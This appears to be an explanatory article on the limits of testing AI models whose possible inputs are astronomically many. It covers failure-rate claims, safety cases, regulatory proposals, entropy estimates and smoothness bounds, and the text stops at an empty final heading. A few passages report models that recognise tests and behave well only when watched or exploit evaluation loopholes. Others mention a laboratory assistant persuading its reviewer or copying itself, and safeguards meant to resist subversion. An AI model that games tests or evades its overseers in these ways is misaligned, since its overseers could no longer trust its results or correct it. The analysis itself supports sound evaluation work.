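# The size of language and multimodal input spaces and the limits of test coverage

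## What passing a finite set of tests can establish

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A program that converts a date into a day of the week accepts so few inputs that a tester can try them all. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, accept almost any text, and many also accept images, audio and files. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of what users might send, but developers, regulators and users want to know how the model will behave on the rest. How much they can learn from a finite set of tests depends on what they want to know and what they are willing to assume about the untested inputs.

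### Inputs, tests and failures

A system's input space is the set of all inputs it accepts. Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are often fragments of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Because that number is finite, the input space is finite too, though far too large for anyone to test every input.

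A test suite is the finite set of inputs that someone has tried, with a way of judging the outputs. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is a failure. For a date program, the grader only has to compare the output with a calendar. Free text is harder to grade. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer-service model, whose reply counts as incorrect if it is accurate but rude, or polite but wrong. Some testing tools use another language model as the grader. That model also makes mistakes, which affect any figure taken from the suite.

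Current test suites also mostly measure correctness. Hudson and colleagues found that in a popular collection of 76 public benchmarks, which are standard test suites for comparing models, 74 measured correctness, one measured fairness and one measured robustness. None of the five open-source testing tools they examined in March 2024 addressed test adequacy, which is whether a suite is large or varied enough for its purpose.

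The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution leads to a failure. The distribution must be specified because the same model may have quite different failure rates on homework questions and on messages from people trying to break it. The test distribution is the one testers draw inputs from, and the deployment distribution is the one inputs come from in real use. An upper bound on the failure rate is a number that the rate does not exceed, either with certainty or at a stated level of confidence.

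Unlike most ordinary programs, language models usually select each output token partly by chance, so an input that passes on one run may fail on the next. A single pass therefore does not show that a model will always pass, even on the tested input.

### Four claims a developer might make

Whether a claim about a tested program is true can depend on its wording, as a small example shows. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Suppose a programmer forgets the exception and writes a program that takes any year from 1 to 9999 as input and checks only whether it is divisible by 4. A tester tries 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024 and gets four right answers, but the program is wrong for 75 century years, including 2100.

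X is the input space, T is the test suite, D is a distribution over inputs, and C is a category of inputs. F(x) is 1 if the program fails on input x and 0 otherwise. The developer could claim any of the following.

| Claim | In symbols | Is it true of the faulty program? |
|---|---|---|
| No input fails (a worst-case claim) | F(x) = 0 for every x in X | No: 75 years fail |
| The failure rate is at most p | P(F(x) = 1) ≤ p, with x drawn from D | The rate is 0.75% if all 9,999 years are equally likely, and zero if users only ask about 1901 to 2099 |
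| The failure rate within a category is at most p | P(F(x) = 1, given x in C) ≤ p | The rate is about 76% among century years, if all are equally likely |
| No failure was found | F(x) = 0 for every x in T | Yes |

A worst-case claim implies the other three. A bound on the overall failure rate can allow a much higher rate within a single category. If a category makes up a share q of the distribution, an overall bound of p guarantees only that the failure rate within the category is at most p/q. For example, if a model fails on at most one input in 10,000, and questions about drug doses make up one input in 1,000, the model could still get a tenth of the dosage questions wrong.

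Even a very low failure rate can leave many failures. At one failure per million inputs, a service that handles ten million requests a day will fail about ten times daily. The rate also applies only to inputs drawn from a particular distribution. Someone searching for a failing input is not drawing from that distribution, so only a worst-case claim covers their attempts.

A clean test run by itself establishes only that no failure was found, and even that holds only if the grader was right.

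### Why tests need an added assumption

Passing a finite set of tests does not logically guarantee that a program is correct on untested inputs, however carefully the tests are chosen. If a test suite omits at least one input, a programmer could take any program that passes and add a line that returns a wrong answer for that input alone, and the altered program would still pass every test.

Counting makes the point sharper. A leap-year program gives one of two answers for each of 9,999 years, so there are 2 to the power 9,999 possible patterns of answers. Four passed tests fix four of those answers and leave 2 to the power 9,995 patterns, a number with 3,009 digits. Exactly one of them is right everywhere. Now look at the year 2100: half of the remaining patterns are right about it and half are wrong, which was also the split before anyone ran a test. If every pattern counts equally, the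 four tests carry no information at all about 2100. They become informative only once the tester assumes that some patterns are likelier than others, for instance because people write short programs that follow simple rules. (The faulty program is of course short and follows a simple rule.)

A tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are only finitely many. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's much-quoted remark that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence" is therefore too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra acknowledged this exception. A tester could run all 9,999 years through the leap-year program in under a second and find all 75 errors, but could try every input to a language model only in theory.

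In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved that a properly structured test suite can demonstrate the absence of errors without covering every input. Their theorem depends on the selection criterion, the rule for what a suite must contain. A criterion is reliable if the suites that satisfy it either all pass or all expose a failure. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion exposes it. If a criterion has both properties and a suite that satisfies it passes, the program has no error, because an error would make at least one satisfying suite fail, by validity, and therefore all of them, by reliability.

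The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the two definitions. For the faulty leap-year program, the rule "any four years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable, since every such suite passes, but it is not valid. "Any four years from 1 to 9999" is valid, since some of those suites contain 2100, but it is not reliable. A rule that requires at least one century year not divisible by 400 is both reliable and valid. But a tester would think of that rule only after remembering the exception that the programmer forgot. The rule also stops being reliable if the program has some other fault, such as a typing error that affects only 2036.

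Goodenough and Gerhart wrote that the practical use of the theorem depends on being able to show that a test is reliable, and they gave examples in which running every statement or every path of a program is not enough. The leap-year program is such a case. The years 2019 and 2020 exercise both of its paths, one for "no" and one for "yes".

*Dijkstra was only partially correct about testing* (2019), a blog post, objects to people who use Dijkstra's remark to call testing pointless. It compares the tester to a physicist, who does not drop every apple before concluding that apples fall. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks tests are worthless, but the physicist also relies on an added assumption, that untested apples fall much like tested ones. Long experience and a well-tested theory support that assumption. Software has no such general law, so the tester may lack comparable support.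 For example, a program can handle the years 2099 and 2101 correctly and still be wrong about 2100.

Generalising from passed tests to untested inputs requires an assumption, and that assumption needs particular scrutiny with AI models. A tester of ordinary software can usually assume that a bug does not depend on whether anyone is testing. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that draws on the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from deployment and find loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaved well when it recognised a test and badly otherwise would pass a suite of recognisable tests, and adding more tests of that kind would not expose it.

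Reusing a test suite also causes problems, even if the model does not recognise the tests. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, trial and error against the same tests creates selection pressure that undermines them. Developers who discard each version that fails will end up with one that passes, but it may pass either because they fixed the fault or because the fault now occurs only in cases the tests do not cover.

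### Who asks for more than tests

In safety-critical engineering, developers often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Test results can be part of the evidence, but the argument has to explain why they bear on situations nobody tested. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the same practice for the most capable AI models. It argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that it poses no unacceptable risk.

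*Safety Cases* (2024) describes four categories of such arguments: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. In an inability argument, for example, a developer claims that AI systems are "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting". This is a worst-case claim, because "any" includes settings that no test has reached. The word "realistic" excludes part of the input space, so the developer has to say which part and why users will stay out of it.

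ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants to require a safety case before a system can be built at all. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) sets out the larger plan, which begins with Phase 0, a set of national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for 20 years. One of the policy headings for that phase, as listed in David Wood's *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), would allow deployment only for AI systems with a "valid safety justification".

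Under the heading "No Unbounded AIs", the international edition of ControlAI's short policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a ban on developing and deploying AI systems that have no safety case. It describes safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". In the British edition, the ban covers systems for which nobody can make a robust safety case "regarding capabilities of concern". An argument that the system lacks the capability would meet either wording. The international wording also clearly allows an argument that the system has the capability but won't use it, which is much harder to support by testing.

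Under both wordings the burden of proof lies with the developer. A clean test report does not suffice, because the rule requires an argument, and a developer who has found no failures but cannot explain why untested inputs would produce none would have to stop. Neither edition sets a tolerable failure rate or a level of confidence, and neither explains what makes an argument robust. Both leave it to a new board to define the key thresholds and capabilities for licensing. A regulator who read "won't use" strictly, as a worst-case claim, would have to reject every argument that establishes only a probability, and one who accepted such arguments would have to decide what probability is acceptable.

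Miotti and colleagues place the building of "a robust science and metrology of intelligence" in Phase 2, the last phase of the plan. Metrology is the science of measurement, and Wood explains that the hope is to predict what a new AI system can do before anyone switches it on. Phase 0 therefore calls for justifications that developers may not learn to produce until Phase 2. Until then, the practical effect would be close to a ban on very capable general systems, which is presumably intended, given the aim of Phase 0.

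*A Narrow Path* makes a related distinction in the discussion under its online summary. It uses the term "found systems" for AI that comes out of mathematical optimisation, as opposed to code that people write, to narrow a different rule, a ban on AIs that improve other AIs. The distinction also matters for testing, because a tester can read the leap-year program, see that it contains a single division, and work out which tests are worth running, but a neural network has no comparable text to read.

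ControlAI has since drafted a British bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, as MLex reported in September 2026 in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### Bounding what a system can do

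Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, defines "unbounded" more fully. Under its definition, an AI is unbounded if nobody can justify upper limits on its capabilities that would rule out a catastrophe. The definition depends on what people can justify, so even a harmless system counts as unbounded if nobody can establish such limits.

A Bounded AI, by contrast, is one whose specification is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The specification states how large the system's effects can become and how readily human operators can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain where the system works. Larger or more uncertain possible effects require stronger assurance that operators can interrupt them. Mateusz wants tighter limits outside the domain, where operators have less control.

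One worked example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells or organoids, which are small lab-grown models of organs. Before each experiment goes ahead, a person or conventional automated system that is independent of the assistant assesses its safety. The assistant needs to understand the literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at persuading people or have the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere.

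If the check stops every dangerous experiment, then no prompt can lead to one, including prompts that nobody has thought of, so there is no need to list the inputs. The leap-year program has a bound of this kind without any added check. It can only return "yes" or "no", so no year that anyone types in will make it delete a file, and we can establish this without running any tests. The bound is certain and covers the worst case, but it doesn't establish whether the program's answers are right.

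Checking that a bound on effects holds raises the same difficulty again. Mateusz concedes that restrictions added after training only work on a model that is incapable of getting around them, so the bound on effects depends on a bound on capabilities. Somebody then has to show that the laboratory assistant cannot persuade its reviewer, and the obvious way is to try a finite number of times to make it do so. Relying on interruption also requires assuming that effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the skills that bring the benefits are hard to separate from the skills that do the damage. The examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy, so high-risk domains cover much of what people want AI for.

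Whether useful systems can stay inside such limits is partly an empirical question. Mateusz points to the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, when a model that answered doctoral-level science questions still played noughts and crosses badly. Models have improved so much since then that this is now weak evidence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better example because it is very powerful at one task and does nothing else. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also uses it in a proposal to sort AI systems into risk tiers by how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence they have to a high degree. AlphaFold is in Tier 1 because it has only high intelligence. But because AlphaFold is not a general-purpose model, it shows little about how to bound one.

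Unlike ControlAI and Mateusz, Anthropic's blog post proposes surrounding a model with about six imperfect safeguards, called bumpers, in the expectation that no model of the relevant capability could subvert all of them at once. The post acknowledges that this "largely gives up on" highly confident, principled arguments for safety, but defends it as the best approach available if progress continues at its present speed. Under ControlAI's rule, a developer who reasoned this way would have to persuade the regulator that such an expectation is a robust argument.

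### What the added assumption can be

Any claim stronger than "no failure was found" requires an assumption about the untested inputs, and the available methods differ mainly in which assumption they rely on. One is that a model that handles an input correctly will also handle nearby inputs correctly. Another is that testers can sort inputs into categories whose members all pass or all fail, so that a few tests from each category are enough. Coverage methods borrowed from software engineering rely on the assumption that a test suite that exercises enough of the code, or enough of a network's internal activity, leaves few places where a fault could go undetected.

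Statistical methods place no limit on how much the inputs differ, but the distribution of inputs in use must be known, and the test inputs must be drawn at random from it. Estimating the rate of failures too rare to appear in any practical test also requires assuming a regular tail, meaning that the rarest failures continue a pattern visible in the more common ones. Mathematical proof can support a worst-case claim about a whole set of inputs without testing each one, but it requires a formal specification, which is an exact statement of what counts as a failure. Nobody has written such a specification for a customer-service reply that must be both accurate and polite.

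## How many distinct inputs text, images, audio, files and long contexts allow

A function that takes one 32-bit number (a string of 32 binary digits) has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. Testing them all at a billion per second takes under five seconds. A function of two such numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, because each value of the first can occur with each value of the second. Testing all of these at the same rate would take about 585 years, although a mathematical proof might still cover them all at once.

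### Text

The count for text depends on the model's vocabulary, which is the list of tokens it can read. One model used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Rounding that down to 10^5 gives 10^5 texts of one token, 10^10 of two tokens and 10^(5n) of n tokens. Our tester could finish the three-token texts in 12 days but would need about 3,200 years for the four-token ones.

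A thousand tokens, or 600 to 800 English words by Google's rule of thumb, allow 10^5,000 different inputs. A million tokens allow 10^5,000,000. Including all shorter texts raises either total by only about one part in 100,000.

Context windows of about a million tokens are now common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* both list windows of about that size, as does *Gemini 4 Neon*, an entry in TrustList's software directory. Models for live conversation can have much smaller windows, and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live* gives an example from December 2026.

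| Model | Inputs | Context window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Text, images | 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Text, images | 1 million tokens |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Text, images, audio, video, PDF files | 1 million tokens |
| Gemini 4 Live (Google) | Text, images, audio, video | 128,000 tokens |

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Long inputs are also expensive to test. At OpenAI's standard prices, a 922,000-token prompt costs about $18 for the input alone. Customers in the highest listed usage tier can send 15,000 requests a minute, or 250 a second, so a billion tests a second is a very generous assumption.

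### Images and audio

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In 24-bit colour, each pixel takes one of 2^24 values, about 16.8 million. A 1024 by 1024 image has 1,048,576 pixels, or 25,165,824 bits, so there are about 10^7,575,668 possible images of that size. A tester that checks a billion images per second could try every two-pixel image in a little over three days, but every three-pixel image would take about 150,000 years.

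An audio recording at 16 kHz contains 16,000 measurements a second, and at 16-bit precision each measurement takes one of 65,536 values. Ten seconds of audio therefore contains 2,560,000 bits, which allows about 10^770,637 possible recordings. Google's stated limit for its Gemini models is about 8.4 hours of audio per request, roughly 3,000 times the length of that ten-second recording.

There are far more possible images than possible texts that use the same number of tokens. OpenAI cuts an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and charges for 1.2 tokens per patch, so a 1024 by 1024 image costs 1,229 tokens. There are about 10^6,145 possible texts of that length and about 10^7,575,668 possible images of that size. The gap is this large because a text token has about 100,000 possible values, while the pixels in a single patch have about 10^7,398 possible combinations.

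### Why the counts multiply

A tester with three questions and four photographs can try each one separately in seven tests, but there are 12 ways to pair a question with a photograph, and a fault may appear in only one pair. For example, "How many of these can I take?" is easy to answer about a picture of biscuits, but a wrong answer about a medicine bottle with a smudged label could be dangerous. A model could answer the question well for the biscuits and copy out the label correctly, yet still give a bad answer when asked the question about the bottle.

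The full counts multiply in the same way. A request that combines 1,000 tokens of text, one 1024 by 1024 image and ten seconds of audio has 10^5,000 × 10^7,575,668 × 10^770,637 possible forms. Adding the exponents gives 10^8,351,305.

Attached files multiply the number of possible inputs. Anthropic accepts PDFs of up to 600 pages in a request, and Google's models treat each page as an image. If one page has N possible versions, a two-page document has N², and the user's question about it multiplies that number further.

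Conversation history also multiplies the number of possible inputs. Each request in a chat resends the full history, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, so the input at the tenth turn is the whole conversation so far. A tester might confirm that a model handles each of 1,000 short messages correctly when it opens a conversation. Those messages can form 1,000^10, or 10^30, different ten-message conversations, without counting the model's replies, which also enter the history and vary by chance.

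The number of possible inputs is finite because everything must fit in the context window and the provider limits the size of a request. OpenAI allows 512 MB per request, so there are at most about 10^1,233,000,000 distinct requests, leaving aside differences in images that a request only links to. The true number is smaller because many of those byte sequences are not valid requests.

### How many of these inputs are plausible

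Almost all of these inputs are noise. Random tokens read as gibberish, and random pixels look like television static. A developer who cares only about inputs people might plausibly send may want to know how many remain without the noise.

The mathematician Claude Shannon developed a way to estimate how many different messages people write in English. Entropy measures how unpredictable a source is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If English carries about one bit per character, a 100-character message is about as unpredictable as 100 coin tosses, so roughly 2^100, or 10^30, different messages would account for nearly everything people write at that length.

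The 93 common characters that Scheibner and colleagues allowed can form about 10^197 strings of 100 characters, of which only about one in 10^167 is plausible. Even testing only the plausible strings would be impractical. Running all 10^30 of them at a billion a second would take 4 × 10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe, and 100 characters is only a sentence or two.

The figure of one bit is hard to confirm by counting how often each string occurs in a large collection of text, because the number of possible strings soon makes counting impractical. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures the entropy of text that models write, assumes an alphabet of about 45 characters. That alphabet allows about 4 million four-character strings and 8.3 billion strings of six characters, the longest context used in the paper.

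Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports his result as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter over sequences of 100 letters. It also lists later estimates by other methods: 1.25 to 1.35 bits from gambling on the next letter, 1.46 from data compression and 1.77 from matching strings.

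The spread matters because the estimate is in an exponent. There are about 10^39 plausible 100-character messages at 1.3 bits per character and about 10^18 at 0.6 bits. Our tester could finish the smaller set in 37 years. But Shannon's range measures how uncertain a letter is when about 100 letters before it are already known. The early characters of a message are harder to guess, so 0.6 bits is too low an average for a message of only 100 characters.

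Scheibner and colleagues replaced the human guessers with four language models. A model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability it gave to the token that actually came next determines how many bits are needed to encode that token. At 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. For web text, the uncertainty was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, although Shannon had thought it levelled off at around 100. Poetry was less predictable, and its uncertainty seemed to level off. The results suggest that, with enough context, the uncertainty for some collections of text is less than half a bit per character.

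The newer estimates therefore change little for short messages, and for long ones they rule out a great many inputs but still leave too many to test. A million tokens of English is about 4 million characters, which allows about 10^1,204,120 plausible texts at one bit per character and about 10^602,060 at half a bit.

These figures could still be too high. Worse predictions take more bits, so a model's average number of bits is an upper bound on the entropy of English, and a better model might give a lower figure. Wolfgang Hilberg proposed in 1990 that the uncertainty per character falls as one over the square root of the length already read, which would take it towards zero. If it were one bit after 100 characters, it would be a tenth of a bit after 10,000 and a two-hundredth after 4 million. The total over all 4 million characters would still be nearly 40,000 bits, or about 10^12,000 plausible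 texts. Scheibner and colleagues found that the decline at long range is much slower than earlier short-range data suggested, so the real number of plausible texts is probably far larger.

The estimates also cover only part of what people plausibly send. Scheibner and colleagues used English text in common characters, but users also write in other languages, paste in code and mix all of these in one message.

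Realistic images are likewise a tiny fraction of all possible images, and their intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which they vary) is far smaller than their number of pixels. Even so, people can photograph a great many different scenes, and each photograph can accompany any plausible message.

### What preprocessing removes

Software changes an input before the model receives it, and some of those changes make different inputs identical. If two files are identical when they reach the model, they have the same probability of failure, so a test of one is also a test of the other. This is true however the model behaves, as long as the preprocessing works as documented.

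A photograph's file may record the date, camera and location, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes this metadata to the model. Copies of a picture that differ only in their metadata are therefore a single input. Anthropic also uses only the first frame of an animation, so changing later frames does not create a distinct input.

Resizing removes much more. At the "low" detail setting for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shrinks images to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. There are about 10^1,893,917 possible images at 512 by 512 and 10^7,575,668 at 1024 by 1024, so on average at least 10^5,681,751 originals shrink to each small image. At the "high" setting, a 2048 by 2048 image shrinks to 1600 by 1600. A 1024 by 1024 image keeps its size at both the "high" and default settings.

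Anthropic cuts images into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. For its newer models, it shrinks any image that is more than 2,576 pixels on its longer side or needs more than 4,784 patches, so a 3840 by 2160 image becomes 2576 by 1449. These models therefore receive at most about 3.75 million pixels per image, which allows up to about 10^27,000,000 distinct images of any given shape. The limits are tighter for older models, and Anthropic's example of a scanned page shrinks from 1075 by 1520 pixels to 924 by 1307.

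Anthropic warns that resizing images can make text less legible, so a contract with a clause in small print could reach the model looking almost the same as one without it. A person grading the answer against the original file would see a mistake, although the model may never have received the clause in readable form.

Cutting an image into patches discards nothing, because the patches together contain every pixel. The model then converts each patch into a list of numbers, which may lose detail. Even if this conversion reduced each patch to one of only 100,000 possibilities, like a text token, a 1024 by 1024 image has 1,024 patches, so there would still be 10^5,120 different images.

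Tokenisation removes even less. It usually preserves the text exactly, so two different texts remain different inputs. But the software always splits a given text in the same way, so some sequences of tokens never arise, and the figure of 10^5,000 for 1,000 tokens is too high as a count of texts. Counting only texts of exactly 1,000 characters, drawn from the 93 common ones, gives a lower limit. If every character has its own token, each of these texts fits in 1,000 tokens, and there are about 10^1,968 of them.

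Preprocessing would have to remove almost all the information in an input to make exhaustive testing possible. Running a billion tests a second for a year covers about 3 × 10^16 inputs, roughly the number that 55 bits can represent. The smallest image considered here, at 512 by 512 pixels, contains more than six million bits.

### Why noise still matters

A developer estimating an overall failure rate can ignore unreadable inputs if they are rare enough. If they make up one request in a million, they can add at most one in a million to the rate. A worst-case claim has to cover them however rare they are, and someone running an automated search for a failing input has no reason to stick to readable English.

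Inputs can also be noisy by accident, because of damaged files, bad microphones or crumpled receipts. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on low-quality, rotated or very small images, and that heavy compression can make text in a picture hard to read. A developer could reject such inputs, but would then need to build and test a filter that separates poor but usable scans from useless ones.

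Testing only on noise would be no better. If a tester drew 100-character strings with every string equally likely, practically none would be a plausible message. A model could have an extremely low failure rate on such strings and still fail on every sentence a person might write.

A plausible input can also contain noise that is hard to notice. In a 24-bit photograph, three numbers set the colour of each pixel, and changing the last binary digit of any of them alters the colour too slightly for most people to see. A single 1024 by 1024 photograph has about 10^946,958 variants that look like the same picture, and an attacker can choose among them.

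## Whether similar inputs can stand in for one another

A tester who sees a model read a photo of a stop sign correctly will usually assume it can also read a slightly brighter copy. If the model's behaviour changes little between similar inputs, testing one input can stand in for testing those near it, and a finite number of tests can cover an input space too large to enumerate.

To state the assumption exactly, give each input x a score s(x) that is above zero when the model passes, and higher the more comfortably it passes. The tester also needs a distance d(x, y) between any two inputs. The score satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

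|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Moving a distance of 1 can then change the score by at most L. If a tested input scores m, every input less than m/L away must also pass, because the score cannot fall to zero over so short a distance.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and L, the most the score can change per unit of brightness, is 2. Tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 put every brightness within 0.1 of a tested one, and over that distance the score can fall by at most 0.2. If all five tests score above 0.2, the score stays above 0 and the model passes at every brightness. Five tests are enough to support this worst-case claim, but the tester has to get L from a source other than their results.

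Even the faulty leap-year program satisfies a Lipschitz condition. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the score drops by 2 between 2099 and 2100, so the Lipschitz constant L is 2. A passed test then guarantees correct answers only for inputs less than half a year away, which includes no other year. Any program with finitely many inputs has some Lipschitz constant, so the condition only helps if someone can show that the constant is small.

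### How many tests it takes to cover a set

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain it. Here each ball contains the inputs within that radius of one test input. If photographs vary in brightness and blur, five settings of each give 25 combinations, and a third property with five settings raises the total to 125.

Suppose inputs vary in d independent properties, each running from 0 to 1, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one property. If each test covers a cell of width e, covering every input takes about (1/e)^d tests. Placing the tests more cleverly does not reduce this number, because each cell fills only e^d of the volume. With 30 properties and e = 0.1, the tester needs 10^30 tests, roughly the number of plausible 100-character messages in English.

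The number of dimensions therefore matters far more than anything else in the calculation. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but neighbouring pixels tend to match and objects have familiar shapes, so photographs have a far lower intrinsic dimension. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this dimension for seven image collections. Their estimates for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were between 26 and 43.

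The method estimates dimension from how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. For each image, the method finds the k nearest other images and takes the logarithm of the k-th distance divided by each shorter one. The estimate is one divided by the average of these logarithms. With k = 5, the estimate for ImageNet is 38 dimensions, which means an image's four nearest neighbours are on average only about 2.6% closer than its fifth.

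| Dimensions | What they describe | Tests at e = 0.5 | Tests at e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Handwritten digits (MNIST), lowest estimate | 128 | 10^7 |
| 13 | Handwritten digits, highest estimate | 8,192 | 10^13 |
| 26 | ImageNet, lowest estimate | 67 million | 10^26 |
| 43 | ImageNet, highest estimate | 8.8 trillion | 10^43 |
| 150,528 | Every number in a 224 by 224 picture | 10^45,313 | 10^150,528 |

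Low intrinsic dimension removes almost all of the exponent, and at the coarsest resolution it makes running every test feasible. At a billion tests per second, our tester would finish all 8.8 trillion in under two and a half hours. But e = 0.5 means two settings per property, such as dark and bright, and the model would have to behave almost uniformly across each half. At e = 0.1, even the lower ImageNet estimate requires about 3 billion years of testing. A million tests spread evenly over 26 dimensions would provide only 1.7 settings per dimension.

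The estimates are uncertain because the method assumes that images are independent samples and are evenly spread within small neighbourhoods, and nobody knows whether either assumption holds for photographs. Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures of one dog breed, made by an image generator that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. They fixed all but ten of the numbers, so the pictures could vary in at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled around ten. That supports the method for generated pictures of that breed. The figure of 26 to 43 comes from ImageNet, which contains few of the scanned forms and screenshots that people send to chatbots. It also does not cover damaged files or an attacker's altered pixels, because random noise adds dimensions of its own.

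*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) reports dimensions of roughly 5 to 15 for text, with scientific prose near 8 and fiction near 10.5. These figures measure how varied a single text is internally. A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, and the dimension is estimated from the cloud of points that the tokens of one text form. The estimate does not measure how many directions separate one text from another, so a dimension of 8 does not imply that 10^8 tests cover scientific prose at e = 0.1.

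The range is also narrower because the team discarded any text with an estimate outside 2 to 18. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) warns that different estimation methods give different values on real data. There is therefore no usable value of d in (1/e)^d for the space of all plausible prompts.

### Whether new inputs lie between tested ones

Instead of testing a fine grid of inputs, testers might test only the extremes and assume that everything between them behaves similarly. Here, "between" means inside the convex hull of the tested points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The convex hull of three points on a page is the triangle they form.

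In high dimensions, a new point almost never lies between earlier ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that as d grows, a new point drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of earlier draws (the set of all their weighted averages) unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. At 100 dimensions, that is 11 trillion points. They found the same pattern in a trained network's internal representation of ImageNet images. When they kept 10 of the representation's 512 numbers, 90% of new images fell inside the convex hull of a million training images. This dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

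*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the boundary. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of a ball's volume lies within the outermost 5% of its radius.

Low intrinsic dimension does not help here. Balestriero and colleagues show that the dimension of the smallest flat space containing all the data is what matters, and data on a single winding curve can need a flat space of many dimensions.

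An input can lie outside the convex hull of the tested inputs and still be very close to one of them. Suppose a thousand evenly spaced points on a circle are joined into a polygon. Any new point on the circle lies outside the polygon, yet it is within about 0.3% of the radius of a marked point. A model could treat the two points alike, and a Lipschitz bound would apply as usual. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will perform, because image models routinely do well there. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which also found every test image outside the hull, describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited". The convex-hull result therefore rules out one justification for trusting untested inputs, that they lie between tested ones, but does not affect the argument from distance.

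### What counts as near for a language model

Distance is harder to define for text than for brightness. If it is measured by the number of tokens changed, "Take the tablets with food" is very close to "Do not take the tablets with food". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out the opposite problem, that a paraphrase can keep the meaning and still be many edits away. A distance in meaning avoids both problems in principle, but another model has to compute it, and different models give different distances for the same two texts, especially in specialised fields.

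Mathematical results also address how much a language model's output can change when its input changes slightly. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are built around self-attention, the step in which the model weighs each token against the others. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. This means there is no fixed limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input. Real inputs are bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes, so a finite constant exists, but it may be large.

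*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives an upper bound on how much one self-attention step can amplify a small change in its input. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens. On ordinary text in two older models, the measured amplification grew more slowly, with the fourth root. Going from a thousand tokens to a million would multiply the amplification by about 5.6 at the measured rate and by about 32 at the bound's rate.

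Lipschitz constants also multiply from one layer to the next, as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) explains. If each of 60 layers could double the difference between two inputs, the bound for the whole model would be 2^60, or about 10^18, and passing a test on one input would guarantee almost nothing about other inputs. The real model may be much less sensitive than its bound allows. Experiments are needed to tell whether it is stable enough for similar inputs to stand in for one another, and researchers have run many.

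### Rewording and reformatting

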